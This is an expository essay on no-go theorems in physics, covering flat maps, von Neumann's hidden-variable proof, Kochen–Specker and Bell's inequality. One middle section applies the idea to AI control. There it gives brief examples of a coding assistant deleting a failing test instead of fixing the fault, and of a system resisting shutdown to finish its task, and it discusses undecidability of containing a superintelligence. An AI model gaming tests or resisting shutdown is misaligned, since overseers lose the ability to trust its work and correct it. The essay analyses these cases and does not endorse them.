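# No-go theorems in physics and claimed impossibility proofs for AI: when should research stop?

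## What a no-go theorem is and what it could mean to halt research

A no-go theorem is a proof that a goal is inconsistent with stated premises. People usually read such a proof as showing that no one can reach the goal. The term comes from theoretical physics, where researchers have proved such theorems about what could underlie the probabilities of quantum mechanics and about how the symmetries of particles can combine. More recently, researchers have offered similar proofs about artificial intelligence, for example that a certain design cannot perform a certain task, or that no procedure can guarantee that an AI system stays under human control.

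No-go theorems have a mixed record in physics as reasons to stop research. In *No-Go Theorems*, a philosophical study of how physicists use these results, Dardashti (2021) points out that they have stopped whole research programmes (lines of work that share a goal and methods, and that can outlive the failure of a single theory). In several of those cases, physicists later reached the goal the theorem had seemed to rule out. Other theorems have held, most notably Bell's theorem of 1964. Whether a theorem held depended mostly on what it assumed.

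### The five parts of a no-go theorem

Dardashti divides a no-go theorem into five parts. The goal is what someone hopes to achieve or to prove unachievable. The premises are substantive claims about the world or about what a solution must be like; Dardashti, writing about physics, calls them physical assumptions. The representation is the mathematics that stands for those premises, together with the methods of derivation. The framework is the setting of the proof, which may be pure mathematics, an established theory or a simplified model. Background facts are well-supported claims that the derivation doesn't use but the outcome has to respect. A no-go result exists when a consequence of the premises, in that representation and framework, contradicts the goal or the background facts.

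The "either" covers cases where the goal itself conflicts with the premises and cases where a theorist can reach the goal only by contradicting something already known. Bell's theorem is an example of the second. Anyone can write down a theory of the kind it concerns, but the theory's predictions disagree with those of quantum mechanics, which experiments have confirmed.

In both situations the proof establishes only that the five parts conflict. At least one has to go, and logic alone does not settle which. Physicists who work on these theorems acknowledge this. In *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, Del Santo and Gisin (2026) define a no-go theorem as an argument that certain assumptions are jointly incompatible with certain predictions, so that physicists must abandon at least one assumption. *A no-go theorem for theories that decohere to quantum mechanics* (2017) goes through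 its own assumptions and suggests how a future theory could violate each one and escape the conclusion. Evading a theorem means reaching the goal, or something close enough to it, by dropping a premise, which leaves the proof valid.

### An example: flat maps of a round Earth

No flat map of a globe, or of any patch of it, however small, can keep all distances in proportion. According to *On the Marinus-Ptolemy and Delisle-Euler conical maps* (Miyachi, Ohshika and Papadopoulos, 2025), this follows from theorems that Greek geometers already had.

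Distances alone prove that a flat map of a large patch of the globe can't keep every distance to scale. The North Pole and two points on the equator a quarter of the way around the world from each other are all about 10,000 km apart, so on a map with a single scale they must form an equilateral triangle. The point on the equator halfway between the two equatorial points is also about 10,000 km from the pole on the globe. On the map, it must fall in the middle of one side of the triangle, which at the map's scale is only about 8,660 km from the pole. The map therefore gets at least one distance wrong. For smaller patches, Miyachi and colleagues use a proposition from the *Spherics* of Menelaus, a treatise of the first or second century, that the angles of a triangle on a sphere add up to more than two right angles. The angles of a flat triangle add up to exactly two right angles, so no triangle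 on a sphere has an exact flat copy.

The theorem divides into Dardashti's five parts as follows.

| Part | In the flat-map theorem | What giving it up looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One scale for every distance | Keep some distances, or keep areas or angles instead |
| Premises | The Earth is round and the map is flat | Use a globe |
| Representation | Each place is a point on the sheet, and length on the sheet stands for distance on the ground | Print a table of distances between cities |
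| Framework | Exact geometry | Ask how small the errors can become |
| Background facts | Surveyed distances | Accept a map that contradicts the survey |

Mapmakers have mostly given up the goal and chosen what to distort. In the second century, Ptolemy wrote that it was impossible to keep every parallel of latitude in proportion. He kept the equator and the parallel through Thule, near the northern edge of the world he knew, and gave a separate ratio to the parallel through Rhodes, along which most research on east–west distances had been done. The sixteenth-century Mercator projection preserves angles but inflates land near the poles. *UN approves resolution in support of map that shows Africa's true size* (Prothom Alo) explains that it makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, which is about 14 times larger. In September 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 1 to promote the Equal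 Earth projection, which preserves areas. *UN tells the world* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the resolution does not ban Mercator's map but encourages equal-area maps when relative size matters. The delegates were choosing between distortions, which the theorem allows.

Changing the map itself can also help. Gott, Goldberg and Vanderbei (2021), in *Flat Maps that improve on the Winkel Tripel*, proposed printing the two hemispheres back to back on a disk and measuring distances with a string that may pass over the edge. No distance on their best disk is off by more than 22.2%. On the Winkel Tripel, the projection that National Geographic uses for world maps, distance errors grow without limit near the poles and across the cut in the Pacific. Printing on both sides still cannot make every distance right, because each face is flat and the proof never relied on one-sided printing. A globe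 gets every distance right because it isn't flat. Evading a no-go theorem completely requires dropping a premise that the proof needs.

Readers of a no-go theorem also need to know exactly which goal it rules out. Modern writers often credit the flat-map theorem to Leonhard Euler. Miyachi and colleagues trace this mistake to a poor translation of a paper in which Euler proved that no "perfect" map exists, but meant something different by "perfect". A proof that rules out an exact map also doesn't rule out a good street plan, on which the errors are too small to draw. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues similarly that although Bell's theorem excludes a certain kind of theory of nature, it need not exclude a machine, built on classical principles, that reproduces the same statistics.

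### Laws, conditional bounds and long failure

A no-go theorem requires a proof, but people also call things impossible on other grounds. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, separates three reasons why scientists doubt that progress is possible: a proof against it, an argument that it is out of practical reach, and long effort without success.

Empirical laws such as conservation of energy also rule things out. That law excludes a machine that does work forever without fuel, but it is based on measurement, and a well-attested counterexample would overturn it. An experiment cannot overturn a valid proof, but it can show that a premise is false of the world. Hossenfelder adds that proofs concern mathematical objects, and that no one can verify with certainty that those objects match the things they represent. A no-go theorem about the world therefore depends on empirical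 claims, in its premises or in how its mathematics represents the world.

Computer scientists often work with conditional lower bounds, which are proofs that a task needs at least a certain amount of computation if an unproved hypothesis is true. That amount may be large but still feasible. If someone refutes the hypothesis, the proof stays valid but no longer gives a reason to believe the bound.

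A long record of failure is weaker evidence than any of these, although it can suggest the right conclusion. Squaring the circle means constructing, with straightedge and compass in finitely many steps, a square with the same area as a given circle. The philosopher Anaxagoras was already working on it around 430 BC. The French Royal Academy banned circle squaring in 1775, a decision examined in *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy* (Jacob, 2005). Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the construction impossible only in 1882. His paper, quoted in *The Transcendence of π and the Squaring of the Circle* (2020), opens with the remark that people generally believed the task was impossible because so many attempts had failed, but that a proof had been lacking.

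The Academy was right about the mathematics, 107 years early, but it had no statement of the conditions under which the task is impossible. *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019) recounts that P. L. Wantzel had supplied one for a related problem in 1837, when he proved that no one can divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with straightedge and compass. Gott and colleagues note that people have done it with other tools. Archimedes used two marks on the straightedge, and Hisashi Abe folded paper in 1980. An impossibility proof has to specify the tools it allows, so anyone looking for a way around it can start with that restriction.

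Hossenfelder concludes that no one can be certain that something is fundamentally impossible in physics, and that a mistaken belief in impossibility can prevent progress. That seems right, but it does not follow that stopping is always a mistake. People drop projects on much weaker grounds than certainty, because their time and money could go elsewhere.

### Futility and danger

Halting research can mean that one scientist drops an idea, that a funder or an academy refuses to consider it, or that a law forbids it. A theorem could support any of these on grounds of futility, because no one can reach the goal, or of danger, because people can build the thing but cannot control it afterwards. The physics theorems bear only on futility. The question of danger arises with AI, where four terms need explaining.

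The architecture of an AI system consists of its components, how they connect and what information each can use. Many current systems are neural networks, which consist of simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths developers adjust through training. Developers can train one copy of an architecture to translate and another to play chess, so a theorem about an architecture can cover many systems. Alignment means that a system pursues what its developers or users intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the fault repaired is misaligned in a small way. Controllability means that people can keep a system within limits they set and can correct or stop it. Some definitions of controllability require a guarantee for every possible situation, while others require only high reliability. Corrigibility is a system's own disposition to accept correction,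 modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A system can have one of these properties without having the others. For example, a misaligned system behind strong enough barriers may be controllable without being corrigible, and a system that pursues exactly what its users asked for may resist shutdown because shutdown would leave the task unfinished.

A theorem showing that an architecture cannot perform a task counts against pursuing that architecture for the task. It is not a reason to give up the task, since another design might be able to perform it, or to fear the architecture.

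Suppose instead that a theorem shows that no method can guarantee control of a sufficiently capable system. Some people draw this conclusion from a proof that containing a superintelligence is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm gives the right answer in every instance. The theorem could be a reason to stop searching for a guaranteed method of control, because the search is futile, or to stop building the system, because it is dangerous. The worst response would be for a laboratory to give up on control and keep building.

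The argument from danger also depends on claims that the theorem does not prove. It holds only if people can build the system, if losing control is likely and harmful enough to outweigh the benefits, and if people need the guarantee that the theorem rules out, when a weaker one might be enough. But the argument may not need a proof. If physicists wrongly abandon a goal, someone else may still make the discovery, whereas developers who wrongly go ahead with an uncontrollable system may get no second attempt. Evidence well short of a theorem could therefore justify stopping them.

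### Quantum measurement and hidden variables

The oldest of the disputes in physics concerns measurement. Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms, light and other very small things, describes a system by a state, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each measurement result. An electron has a property called spin, which physicists can measure along any direction they choose. They always get one of two results, "up" or "down". They can prepare many electrons in exactly the same state and still find that half give "up" and half give "down". The theory gives the probability of one half but doesn't explain why a particular electron gave one result rather than the other. With a tossed coin, everyone assumes that the speed and angle of the toss decide the result, and that the probability reflects ignorance of them. A hidden variable would play a similar part for the electron. It is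 a property, absent from the quantum description, that would fix the result or help to fix it. As Del Santo and Gisin explain, it may only change the probabilities, and experimenters then observe an average over its possible values. Physicists cannot measure an electron's spin along two different directions at once. They call such measurements incompatible, and call measurements they can make together compatible.

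Quantum mechanics already predicted experimental results correctly, so no observation forced physicists to look for hidden variables. Dardashti describes the search as partly metaphysical, a hope for a coherent account of what exists, though it can also be an attempt to find a foundation for the theory's unusual probabilities. The same no-go theorem can matter much more to a physicist with one of these aims than to a physicist with the other.

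## Von Neumann and Kochen–Specker: two proofs against hidden variables

In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, which gave the theory much of its modern mathematical form. The book contains an argument against hidden variables that many physicists later cited as proof that no hidden-variable theory was possible, but David Bohm published such a theory in 1952. In 1967 the mathematicians Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published a stronger theorem with weaker premises. Their theorem remains valid, but it doesn't rule out Bohm's theory, which violates one of those premises.

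### Von Neumann's argument

Quantum mechanics represents every measurable quantity by an operator. For the spin of one electron, an operator is a square table of four numbers, and there are rules for adding and multiplying such tables. The operator determines which results a measurement may give. Two quantities are compatible if multiplying their operators gives the same answer in either order.

Von Neumann considered ensembles, which are large collections of systems. If hidden variables fixed the result of every measurement, someone who knew their values could sort an ensemble into groups, and within each group a given measurement would always have the same result. Von Neumann argued that no such group can exist. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out the four assumptions he used:

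- Every physical quantity has an average in every ensemble, and a quantity that is never negative doesn't have a negative average.
- The average of a sum of quantities is the sum of their averages, even when no one can measure the quantities together.
- Each physical quantity has its own operator, and the square of the quantity (or any other function of it) has the square of that operator (or the same function of it).
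- The operator of a sum of quantities is the sum of their operators.

From these assumptions von Neumann derived the formula that quantum mechanics uses for averages, Exp(R) = Tr(UR). R is the operator of the quantity, U is an operator that describes the ensemble, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix UR. If spin "up" counts as +1 and "down" as −1, the formula implies that every ensemble of electrons has some direction along which the average spin is zero. Each single result is +1 or −1, so along that direction half the electrons give one result and half give the other. Therefore no ensemble that satisfies the four assumptions can have a fixed result for every measurement.

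The derivation is valid, so a hidden-variable theory must violate at least one of its assumptions. The assumption that averages always add is the easiest to drop, as the example of a single electron shows.

### Why the values of a single electron need not add

Write X for an electron's spin along one axis and Y for its spin along a perpendicular axis. Their operators satisfy X² = Y² = 1 and XY = −YX. Squaring the sum gives

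(X + Y)² = X² + Y² + XY + YX = 2,

so a measurement of X + Y can only give +√2 or −√2, about 1.41 either way. Experimenters can carry out this measurement by turning their magnet to the direction halfway between the two axes. The spin along that direction is again +1 or −1, and they multiply it by √2.

Suppose hidden variables give the electron definite values of X and Y. Each value is +1 or −1, so their sum is −2, 0 or 2. But measuring X + Y can only give √2 or −√2, so the hidden value of X + Y cannot be the sum of the hidden values of X and Y.

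The averages do add. Among many electrons that all have X = +1, half give Y = +1 and half give Y = −1, so the averages of X and Y are 1 and 0. Along the halfway direction, about 85% give "up" and 15% give "down", so X + Y is +√2 or −√2 in those proportions and its average is 1, the sum of the two separate averages.

Von Neumann required every group sorted by hidden variables to satisfy the rule for averages. Within such a group every electron gives the same result, so the average equals that result and the individual values must also add, which is impossible. In *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966), Bell objected that there is no reason to require this of each group, because hidden variables only have to reproduce the quantum averages when the groups are mixed together again. X, Y and X + Y are incompatible, since each needs its own orientation of the magnet, so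 no experiment shows that their values fail to add.

Bell also constructed a small hidden-variable model of one electron's spin. Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, gives a simpler version. Suppose experimenters prepare electrons with spin up along a direction **n**, and each electron also carries a random hidden direction **m**. A spin measurement along a direction **a** gives +1 if (**m** + **n**)·**a** is positive and −1 if it is negative. The component of a random direction along a fixed axis is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so the probability of +1 is (1 + **n**·**a**)/2, exactly as in quantum mechanics. Bell attached no physical meaning to his model and only wanted to show that nothing at the level of von Neumann's argument excludes such a model.

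Josef-Maria Jauch and Constantin Piron had published a different version of the proof in 1963. They assumed that if a system is certain to pass test *a* and certain to pass test *b*, it is certain to pass the test "*a* and *b*", as in ordinary logic. For spins along two different directions, quantum mechanics has no state that passes the combined test, which again excludes hidden variables. Bell again answered that the tests are measurements with differently oriented magnets, so the rules for combining true statements need not apply to them.

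### Hermann's objection and Bohm's theory

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, had made essentially the same criticism in 1935. Mermin and Schack quote her remark that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls" with the assumption that averages add. She considered the assumption trivial for quantities that people can measure together, because they can add the two results each time. For other quantities, it holds in ensembles that a quantum state fully describes. But nothing shows that it would still hold for part of an ensemble selected using some newly discovered feature. Insisting that it would means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann wanted to prove.

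Hermann was the first to criticise von Neumann's proof, but few physicists noticed. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, attributes this partly to her publishing the essay in a specialised series of neo-Kantian philosophy and not mentioning von Neumann in the four-page summary she wrote for a well-known science journal. Several leading physicists had, however, read a manuscript of hers in 1933. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, replying on behalf of Niels Bohr, conceded that the mathematics alone cannot exclude a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics, though he thought there were strong physical reasons against one. After long discussions with Werner Heisenberg, Hermann came to agree about the physics. She concluded that looking for hidden variables was pointless because physicists can already identify the causes of a result once they have it.

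Bohm's theory of 1952 was a hidden-variable theory of the kind the proof had seemed to rule out. It completed a proposal that, according to *Bell's Theorem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Louis de Broglie had made in 1926–27. In Bohm's theory, particles have definite positions at all times, and these positions are the hidden variables. The quantum state acts as a wave that guides the particles. Each particle's velocity depends on how the wave's phase (where it is in its cycle) varies with that particle's position, given where all the other particles are at that moment. If the particles start out distributed as quantum mechanics prescribes, their later positions also follow the quantum distribution, so the theory makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics for every experiment.

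Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, uses one of Bohm's examples to explain how this is possible. A particle is in a box with perfectly reflecting walls, in a state of definite energy. According to Bohm's equations, it is at rest, so its momentum is zero. Measuring its momentum changes the wave, which sets the particle moving, and the result is one of two equal and opposite momenta, as quantum mechanics predicts. The particle and the apparatus together produce the measured "momentum", so the quantum operator for momentum doesn't describe a property that the particle already had.

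Einstein, Wolfgang Pauli and Heisenberg all objected to this feature. According to *Hidden Variables* (2024), Pauli called the theory an "uncashable check" because it has no observable consequences of its own. He was criticizing the theory's usefulness while conceding that it was consistent. Von Neumann reportedly also considered it consistent, although he expected trouble extending it to spin.

Bell later said that he had seen the impossible done in Bohm's papers. He wrote his analysis of von Neumann's proof before his more famous 1964 paper, but APS's *November 1964* reports that a misfiled manuscript and unreturned mail delayed its publication until 1966.

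### The dispute over what von Neumann meant

Bell told a magazine in 1988 that von Neumann's proof was "not merely false but foolish". Bub and Dieks, who think Bell and Hermann misread it, take the rule that averages add to be a definition. Von Neumann knew that no one can measure X + Y by measuring X and Y together and adding the results, so he defined X + Y as the quantity whose average, in every ensemble, is the sum of the averages of X and Y. A definition cannot be false, so if hidden variables exist, the assumptions about operators must fail instead. Bub and Dieks point out that von Neumann himself wrote that these assumptions could not hold if hidden parameters existed, and only then added the sentence that Bell quotes, that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false".

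Mermin and Schack reply that the assumptions about operators already define X + Y as the quantity whose operator is the sum of the two operators. With that definition, the rule for averages is a substantive claim, and a theory can drop it for the hidden groups without changing ordinary quantum mechanics. In their view, von Neumann attributed the contradiction to the assumptions about operators and overlooked this possibility.

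If we define X + Y as the sum of the electron's two hidden values, it is −2, 0 or 2, and the magnet in the halfway position doesn't measure it. If we define X + Y as whatever that magnet measures, it isn't the sum of the hidden values. A hidden-variable theory is compatible with either definition. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the derivation is valid and that it doesn't rule out theories like Bohm's. They disagree about whether von Neumann knew that it didn't rule them out.

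*Hidden Variables* also defends von Neumann, and suggests that a mistranslation of the German word *prüfen* ("to test" or "to check") helped create the idea that he had offered a proof. According to the paper, he concluded that hidden variables would require a major modification of quantum mechanics, and that quantum mechanics would already have failed somewhere if they existed. Bohm's theory fits the first conclusion, but the paper concedes that the theory may be a counterexample to the second.

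### How far the proof discouraged research

Mermin writes that von Neumann's proof had "beaten into submission" generations of graduate students who might have tried to build hidden-variable theories. *Grete Hermann* (2008) says that physicists went on regarding hidden variables as impossible for many years because they neglected her work. In 1963, eleven years after Bohm's papers, Jauch and Piron were still calling the proof a "rather decisive answer" (quoted in Dardashti).

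Dieks doubts that von Neumann's proof suppressed much research. He cites physicists and philosophers who understood its limits before Bell wrote about it. Hans Reichenbach said in 1944 that no compelling logical reason ruled out a return of determinism, although no evidence suggested one. The Soviet physicist Dmitry Blokhintsev wrote at about the time of Bohm's papers that the proof did not exclude hidden variables in general. Bohm had studied the proof closely and explained that it covered an "excessively narrow class" of hidden variables. Dieks argues that the proof's critics later exaggerated its influence because a foolish proof by a revered figure helped their campaign against the orthodox interpretation of quantum mechanics.

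This evidence comes mostly from people who had thought hard about the question. We can't infer much from it about students who heard of the proof second-hand, and Mermin doesn't document his claim about them. The best evidence that the proof had some effect is de Broglie's admission in 1953, which Dieks also reports, that he had in recent years taken the theorem to apply more widely than it did. But he had met serious objections to his theory at a conference in 1927, five years before von Neumann's book, so the theorem can't have been his original reason for doubting it. Physicists also had a practical reason to work on other things, since a hidden-variable theory with the same predictions as quantum mechanics gave them nothing new to measure.

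Von Neumann gave advice that went beyond his theorem. He wrote that it would be an exaggeration to declare causality finished, since quantum mechanics had gaps and might even be false, but that there was at the time "no reason and no excuse" for talking about causality in nature. That judgement depended on the success of quantum mechanics as well as on the proof. It was a reasonable opinion in 1932 about where to look, but later readers took it for part of the mathematics, which made it harder to challenge.

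### The Kochen–Specker theorem

Bell's objection to von Neumann does not apply to compatible quantities, which experimenters can measure together. When they measure A, B and A + B together, the results always add, so the hidden values should add too. Kochen and Specker required additivity only for such quantities. *The Kochen-Specker Theorem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the theorem as a contradiction between quantum mechanics and the combination of three premises. The first is that every observable (a quantity that quantum mechanics treats as measurable) has a definite value at all times. The second, called noncontextuality, is that this value doesn't depend on how experimenters measure it, including which compatible observables they measure with it. The third is that the yes-or-no properties of a system correspond one to one with a certain class of operators.

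The original Kochen–Specker proof concerns a particle of spin 1. The square of its spin along any direction is 0 or 1. The spins along three perpendicular directions can't be measured together, but their squares can, and the result is always two 1s and one 0. If these values exist before the measurement, it must be possible to colour every direction red (for 1) or blue (for 0) so that any three perpendicular directions include two red and one blue.

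No such colouring exists. Bell, whose proof was independent of Kochen and Specker's, showed that a red and a blue direction must be separated by a minimum angle, which is about 26.6 degrees in Mermin's presentation. Four steps of 22.5 degrees lead from one of three perpendicular axes to another. Each step is too small for a change of colour, so both axes have the same colour. The same argument applies to the third axis, so all three match, which the rule forbids.

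Kochen and Specker listed 117 directions that nobody can colour by the rule. Mathematicians have since looked for smaller sets, in three dimensions and in higher ones, where abstract vectors replace directions. The dimension is the number of distinct results that the most detailed measurement can have, which is three for a spin-1 particle and four for the spins of two electrons. Frembs (2025) reports in *Coming full circle* that the smallest known set has 31 vectors in three dimensions, where a smaller one may exist, and 18 in higher dimensions, which is the minimum.

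Cabello (2025), in *The simplest Kochen-Specker set*, argues that the number of complete bases is a better measure of simplicity. A complete basis is a full set of mutually perpendicular vectors and corresponds to one measurement. Kochen and Specker's set has 43 bases. Asher Peres reduced the number to 16 in 1991, and no one improved on that for more than thirty years. Cabello's new set has 33 vectors, two more than the smallest known set, but only 14 bases. He suspects that 14 is the minimum for three dimensions and is trying to prove it.

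### The Mermin–Peres square

In four dimensions there is a proof that needs no geometry at all. Mermin devised it from an earlier argument by Peres. It uses two electrons. Write X₁, Y₁ and Z₁ for the spin of electron 1 along three perpendicular axes, and X₂, Y₂ and Z₂ for electron 2. A product such as X₁X₂ is an observable too, with the value +1 if the two spins agree and −1 if they differ. Arrange nine observables in a square:

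| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Product of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | X₁ | X₂ | X₁X₂ | +1 |
| Row 2 | Y₂ | Y₁ | Y₁Y₂ | +1 |
| Row 3 | X₁Y₂ | X₂Y₁ | Z₁Z₂ | +1 |
| Product of the column | +1 | +1 | −1 | |

The three observables in any row or column are compatible. Observables that concern different electrons are always compatible. X₁X₂ and Y₁Y₂ are also compatible. Since XY = −YX, swapping their order changes the sign once for each electron, and the two changes cancel.

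The products in the table also follow from the rules for spin operators. The square of each operator is 1, so in the first two rows and the first two columns everything cancels to +1. The other two products use the rule XYZ = i, where i is the square root of −1. In column 3,

(X₁X₂)(Y₁Y₂)(Z₁Z₂) = (X₁Y₁Z₁)(X₂Y₂Z₂) = i × i = −1.

In row 3 the X and Y of electron 2 come in the opposite order, which changes one sign:

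(X₁Y₂)(X₂Y₁)(Z₁Z₂) = (X₁Y₁Z₁)(Y₂X₂Z₂) = i × (−i) = +1.

Quantum mechanics therefore predicts that whenever experimenters measure a whole row together, the three results multiply to +1. The results in each of columns 1 and 2 also multiply to +1, but those in column 3 multiply to −1. These predictions hold for every state of the two electrons.

If each of the nine observables had a value of +1 or −1 in advance, multiplying all nine values row by row would give (+1)(+1)(+1) = +1, while multiplying them column by column would give (+1)(+1)(−1) = −1. The product cannot be both, so none of the 512 ways of filling in the square works.

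### Noncontextuality and why Bohm's theory survives

Every observable in the square belongs to one row and one column, and the proof gives it the same value in both. Experimenters can measure Z₁Z₂ with the rest of row 3 or with the rest of column 3, but they need a different experiment for each, because the observables in the row are not all compatible with those in the column. If the value of Z₁Z₂ may depend on which experiment they choose, the contradiction disappears. For example, all six products are correct if every value is +1, except that Z₁Z₂ is −1 when they measure it with column 3.

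Bell noticed this weakness in his own version of the theorem. He wrote that he had "tacitly assumed" that the result of a measurement doesn't depend on what else is measured at the same time, when it might reasonably depend on the whole apparatus. Laudisa (2013) agrees in *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, and regards the premises of all such proofs from the 1960s as unreasonable demands on a hidden-variable theory.

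Mermin thinks noncontextuality is a much better assumption than von Neumann's. In quantum mechanics, the proportion of +1 results for Z₁Z₂ is the same whether experimenters measure it with the row or with the column. The obvious explanation is that both experiments reveal the same existing values. In a contextual theory, the individual values change with the experiment, so a theorist has to explain why the changes always cancel out in the statistics. This is a good reason to try noncontextual theories first, but the Kochen–Specker theorem shows that none of them can work. A theorist who still wants hidden variables has to accept the coincidence or explain it in some other way.

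Bohm's theory is contextual. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Kochen-Specker Theorem*, position is the only observable that has a definite value in it, so the theory violates both the premise that all observables have definite values and the premise of noncontextuality. A spin measurement in Bohm's theory consists of sending a particle through a magnet and seeing whether it comes out above or below. If an electron is in an even mixture of "up" and "down" and starts in the upper half of its wave, it will come out above. If experimenters reverse the magnet's field, the same electron starting from the same point still comes out above, but above now counts as "down". The electron had no spin value for the magnet to reveal, and the result depended on its position and on the magnet.

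In Bohm's theory, a magnet acting on one of two entangled particles can immediately change the motion of the other, however far away it is. Bell asked whether every hidden-variable theory has to allow such effects, and in 1964 he proved that any hidden-variable theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics must.

The Kochen–Specker theorem therefore ended the search for noncontextual hidden variables and left contextual ones open. A theorist who knows the theorem can skip a large class of theories that would have failed. Bell regarded all these theorems as lists of conditions that a deeper theory would have to meet. He also remarked that impossibility proofs prove "lack of imagination", a comment Mermin considers unfair to Bell's own work.

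### Measurements of finite precision

Another way around the theorem is to point out that the proof by colouring needs exactly perpendicular directions, and no one can aim a real magnet exactly. In 1999 the physicist David Meyer used a colouring that Chris Godsil and Joseph Zaks had found in 1988 to argue that finite precision "nullifies" the theorem.

The directions whose three coordinates, on a sphere of radius 1, are all fractions can be coloured so that they obey the rule. There is one as close as you like to any direction, so no experiment could show that the others exist. Multiplying the three coordinates by a common denominator and cancelling any common factor leaves three whole numbers whose squares add up to a square. An even square leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 4, and an odd square leaves 1, so exactly one of the three numbers is odd. The direction is blue if the third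 number is the odd one, and red otherwise. If two directions had their odd number in the same place, multiplying their whole numbers pairwise and adding would give an odd number. For perpendicular directions that sum is zero, so their odd numbers are in different places. Among three perpendicular directions, exactly one therefore has its odd number in third place, so one is blue and two are red.

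Adrian Kent extended the argument to every finite dimension in the same year. In 2000 Rob Clifton and Kent constructed hidden-variable models that also reproduce the quantum probabilities as closely as any experiment could check. In these models no observable belongs to two different complete measurements, so its value cannot conflict between them. In Dardashti's terms, Clifton and Kent gave up part of the theorem's representation, the assumption that every suitable operator stands for something people can measure.

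Mermin replied that slight changes in the apparatus change quantum probabilities only slightly, so the theorem still applies to real experiments. Marcus Appleby objected to how measurement works in the models. Directions extremely close together can have unrelated values, so a slightly misaligned measurement reveals almost nothing about the intended direction. The result depends on details of the apparatus too fine to control, which is hard to distinguish from contextuality. Jonathan Barrett and Kent answered in 2004 that the models are still consistent and noncontextual in Kochen and Specker's sense, and that no finite-precision experiment rules them out.

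Physicists have also turned the theorem into inequalities that tolerate small errors. For the square, add the average products of the three rows and of columns 1 and 2, and subtract the average product of column 3. Quantum mechanics predicts 6. With nine fixed values, at least one of the six products must differ from the quantum prediction, so the total is at most 5 − 1 = 4. Gerhard Kirchmair and colleagues measured this sum in 2009 on pairs of trapped calcium ions and found about 5.46 for one of the states they prepared. Their result is strong evidence against any noncontextual theory in which a small misalignment has a small effect. It doesn't refute the models of Clifton and Kent, in which a small misalignment can change all the values. Those models are counterexamples to a claim of strict impossibility, but their erratic values make them a poor explanation of why measurements give consistent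 results.

### Rival definitions of contextuality

Tests of this kind have given contextuality a second meaning, and researchers have since added others. Anyone who calls a system contextual, including those who have applied the term to AI, therefore needs to say which definition they mean. Kochen and Specker asked whether all the observables of a system can be functions of one underlying classical state, preserving every algebraic relation among compatible observables. Later researchers have often asked instead whether the statistics of an experiment violate an inequality that noncontextual models obey. Frembs compares several definitions and shows how they fit into a single mathematical framework, in which they remain different properties.

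Frembs notes that a colouring is necessary for a classical representation but not sufficient. The simplest example is a set of 13 vectors in three dimensions that Sixia Yu and C. H. Oh published in 2012. The set has colourings, so it does not prove the Kochen–Specker theorem in the original way. But in every colouring, at most one of four particular vectors can have the value 1, so under any mixture of colourings, the probabilities of finding 1 for these four vectors add up to at most 1. Quantum mechanics predicts a total of 4/3 in every state, so no noncontextual model reproduces the quantum statistics.

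## Bell's theorem: what it rules out and what it leaves open

Physicists can entangle two particles so that their spins are always opposite when measured along the same direction, however far apart the particles are. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that correlations of this kind show quantum mechanics to be incomplete. *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons* (Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues, 2015) retells the argument with two experimenters, Alice and Bob. Once Alice has measured her particle, she can predict with certainty what Bob will find along the same direction. If nothing she does can affect his distant particle, his result must already have existed. She could have picked any direction, so a result must have existed for each one. The quantum state doesn't contain these results, so they would have to be contained in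 additional variables, known as hidden variables.

Bell proved that hidden variables of this local kind cannot reproduce all the correlations that quantum mechanics predicts.

### The bound of 2 and the quantum value

John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published the simplest version of the argument in 1969, and physicists call its result the CHSH inequality. In each round, Alice picks one of two measurements for her particle and Bob picks one of two for his. Every result is +1 or −1. Suppose that each pair of particles carries predetermined results for all four measurements, A₁ and A₂ for Alice and B₁ and B₂ for Bob. Then for each pair

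A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

If B₁ and B₂ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. Multiplying by A₁ or A₂ can only change the sign, so the whole expression is +2 or −2 for every pair. Its average over many pairs, S, therefore lies between −2 and 2.

Alice and Bob learn only one of the four products from each pair, because each makes only one measurement. But if their choices are independent of the predetermined results, the pairs on which they measure A₁ and B₁ are a fair sample of all the pairs, and so are the other three groups. They can therefore estimate each product's average from its own group and combine the four averages.

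For two electrons with opposite spins, as above, quantum mechanics predicts that the average product of the results is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions of measurement. Let Alice choose between 0° and 90°, and Bob between 225° and 135°. The directions for A₁B₁, A₁B₂ and A₂B₁ are all 135° apart, which gives an average of 1/√2, about 0.71. The directions for A₂B₂ are 45° apart, which gives −1/√2. So

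S = 1/√2 + 1/√2 + 1/√2 − (−1/√2) = 2√2,

or about 2.83, the largest value that quantum mechanics allows. In terms of counts, Alice and Bob want equal results for the first three combinations and opposite results for the fourth. Predetermined results can meet at most three of the four conditions, so with random choices the success rate is at most 75%. The quantum rate is about 85%.

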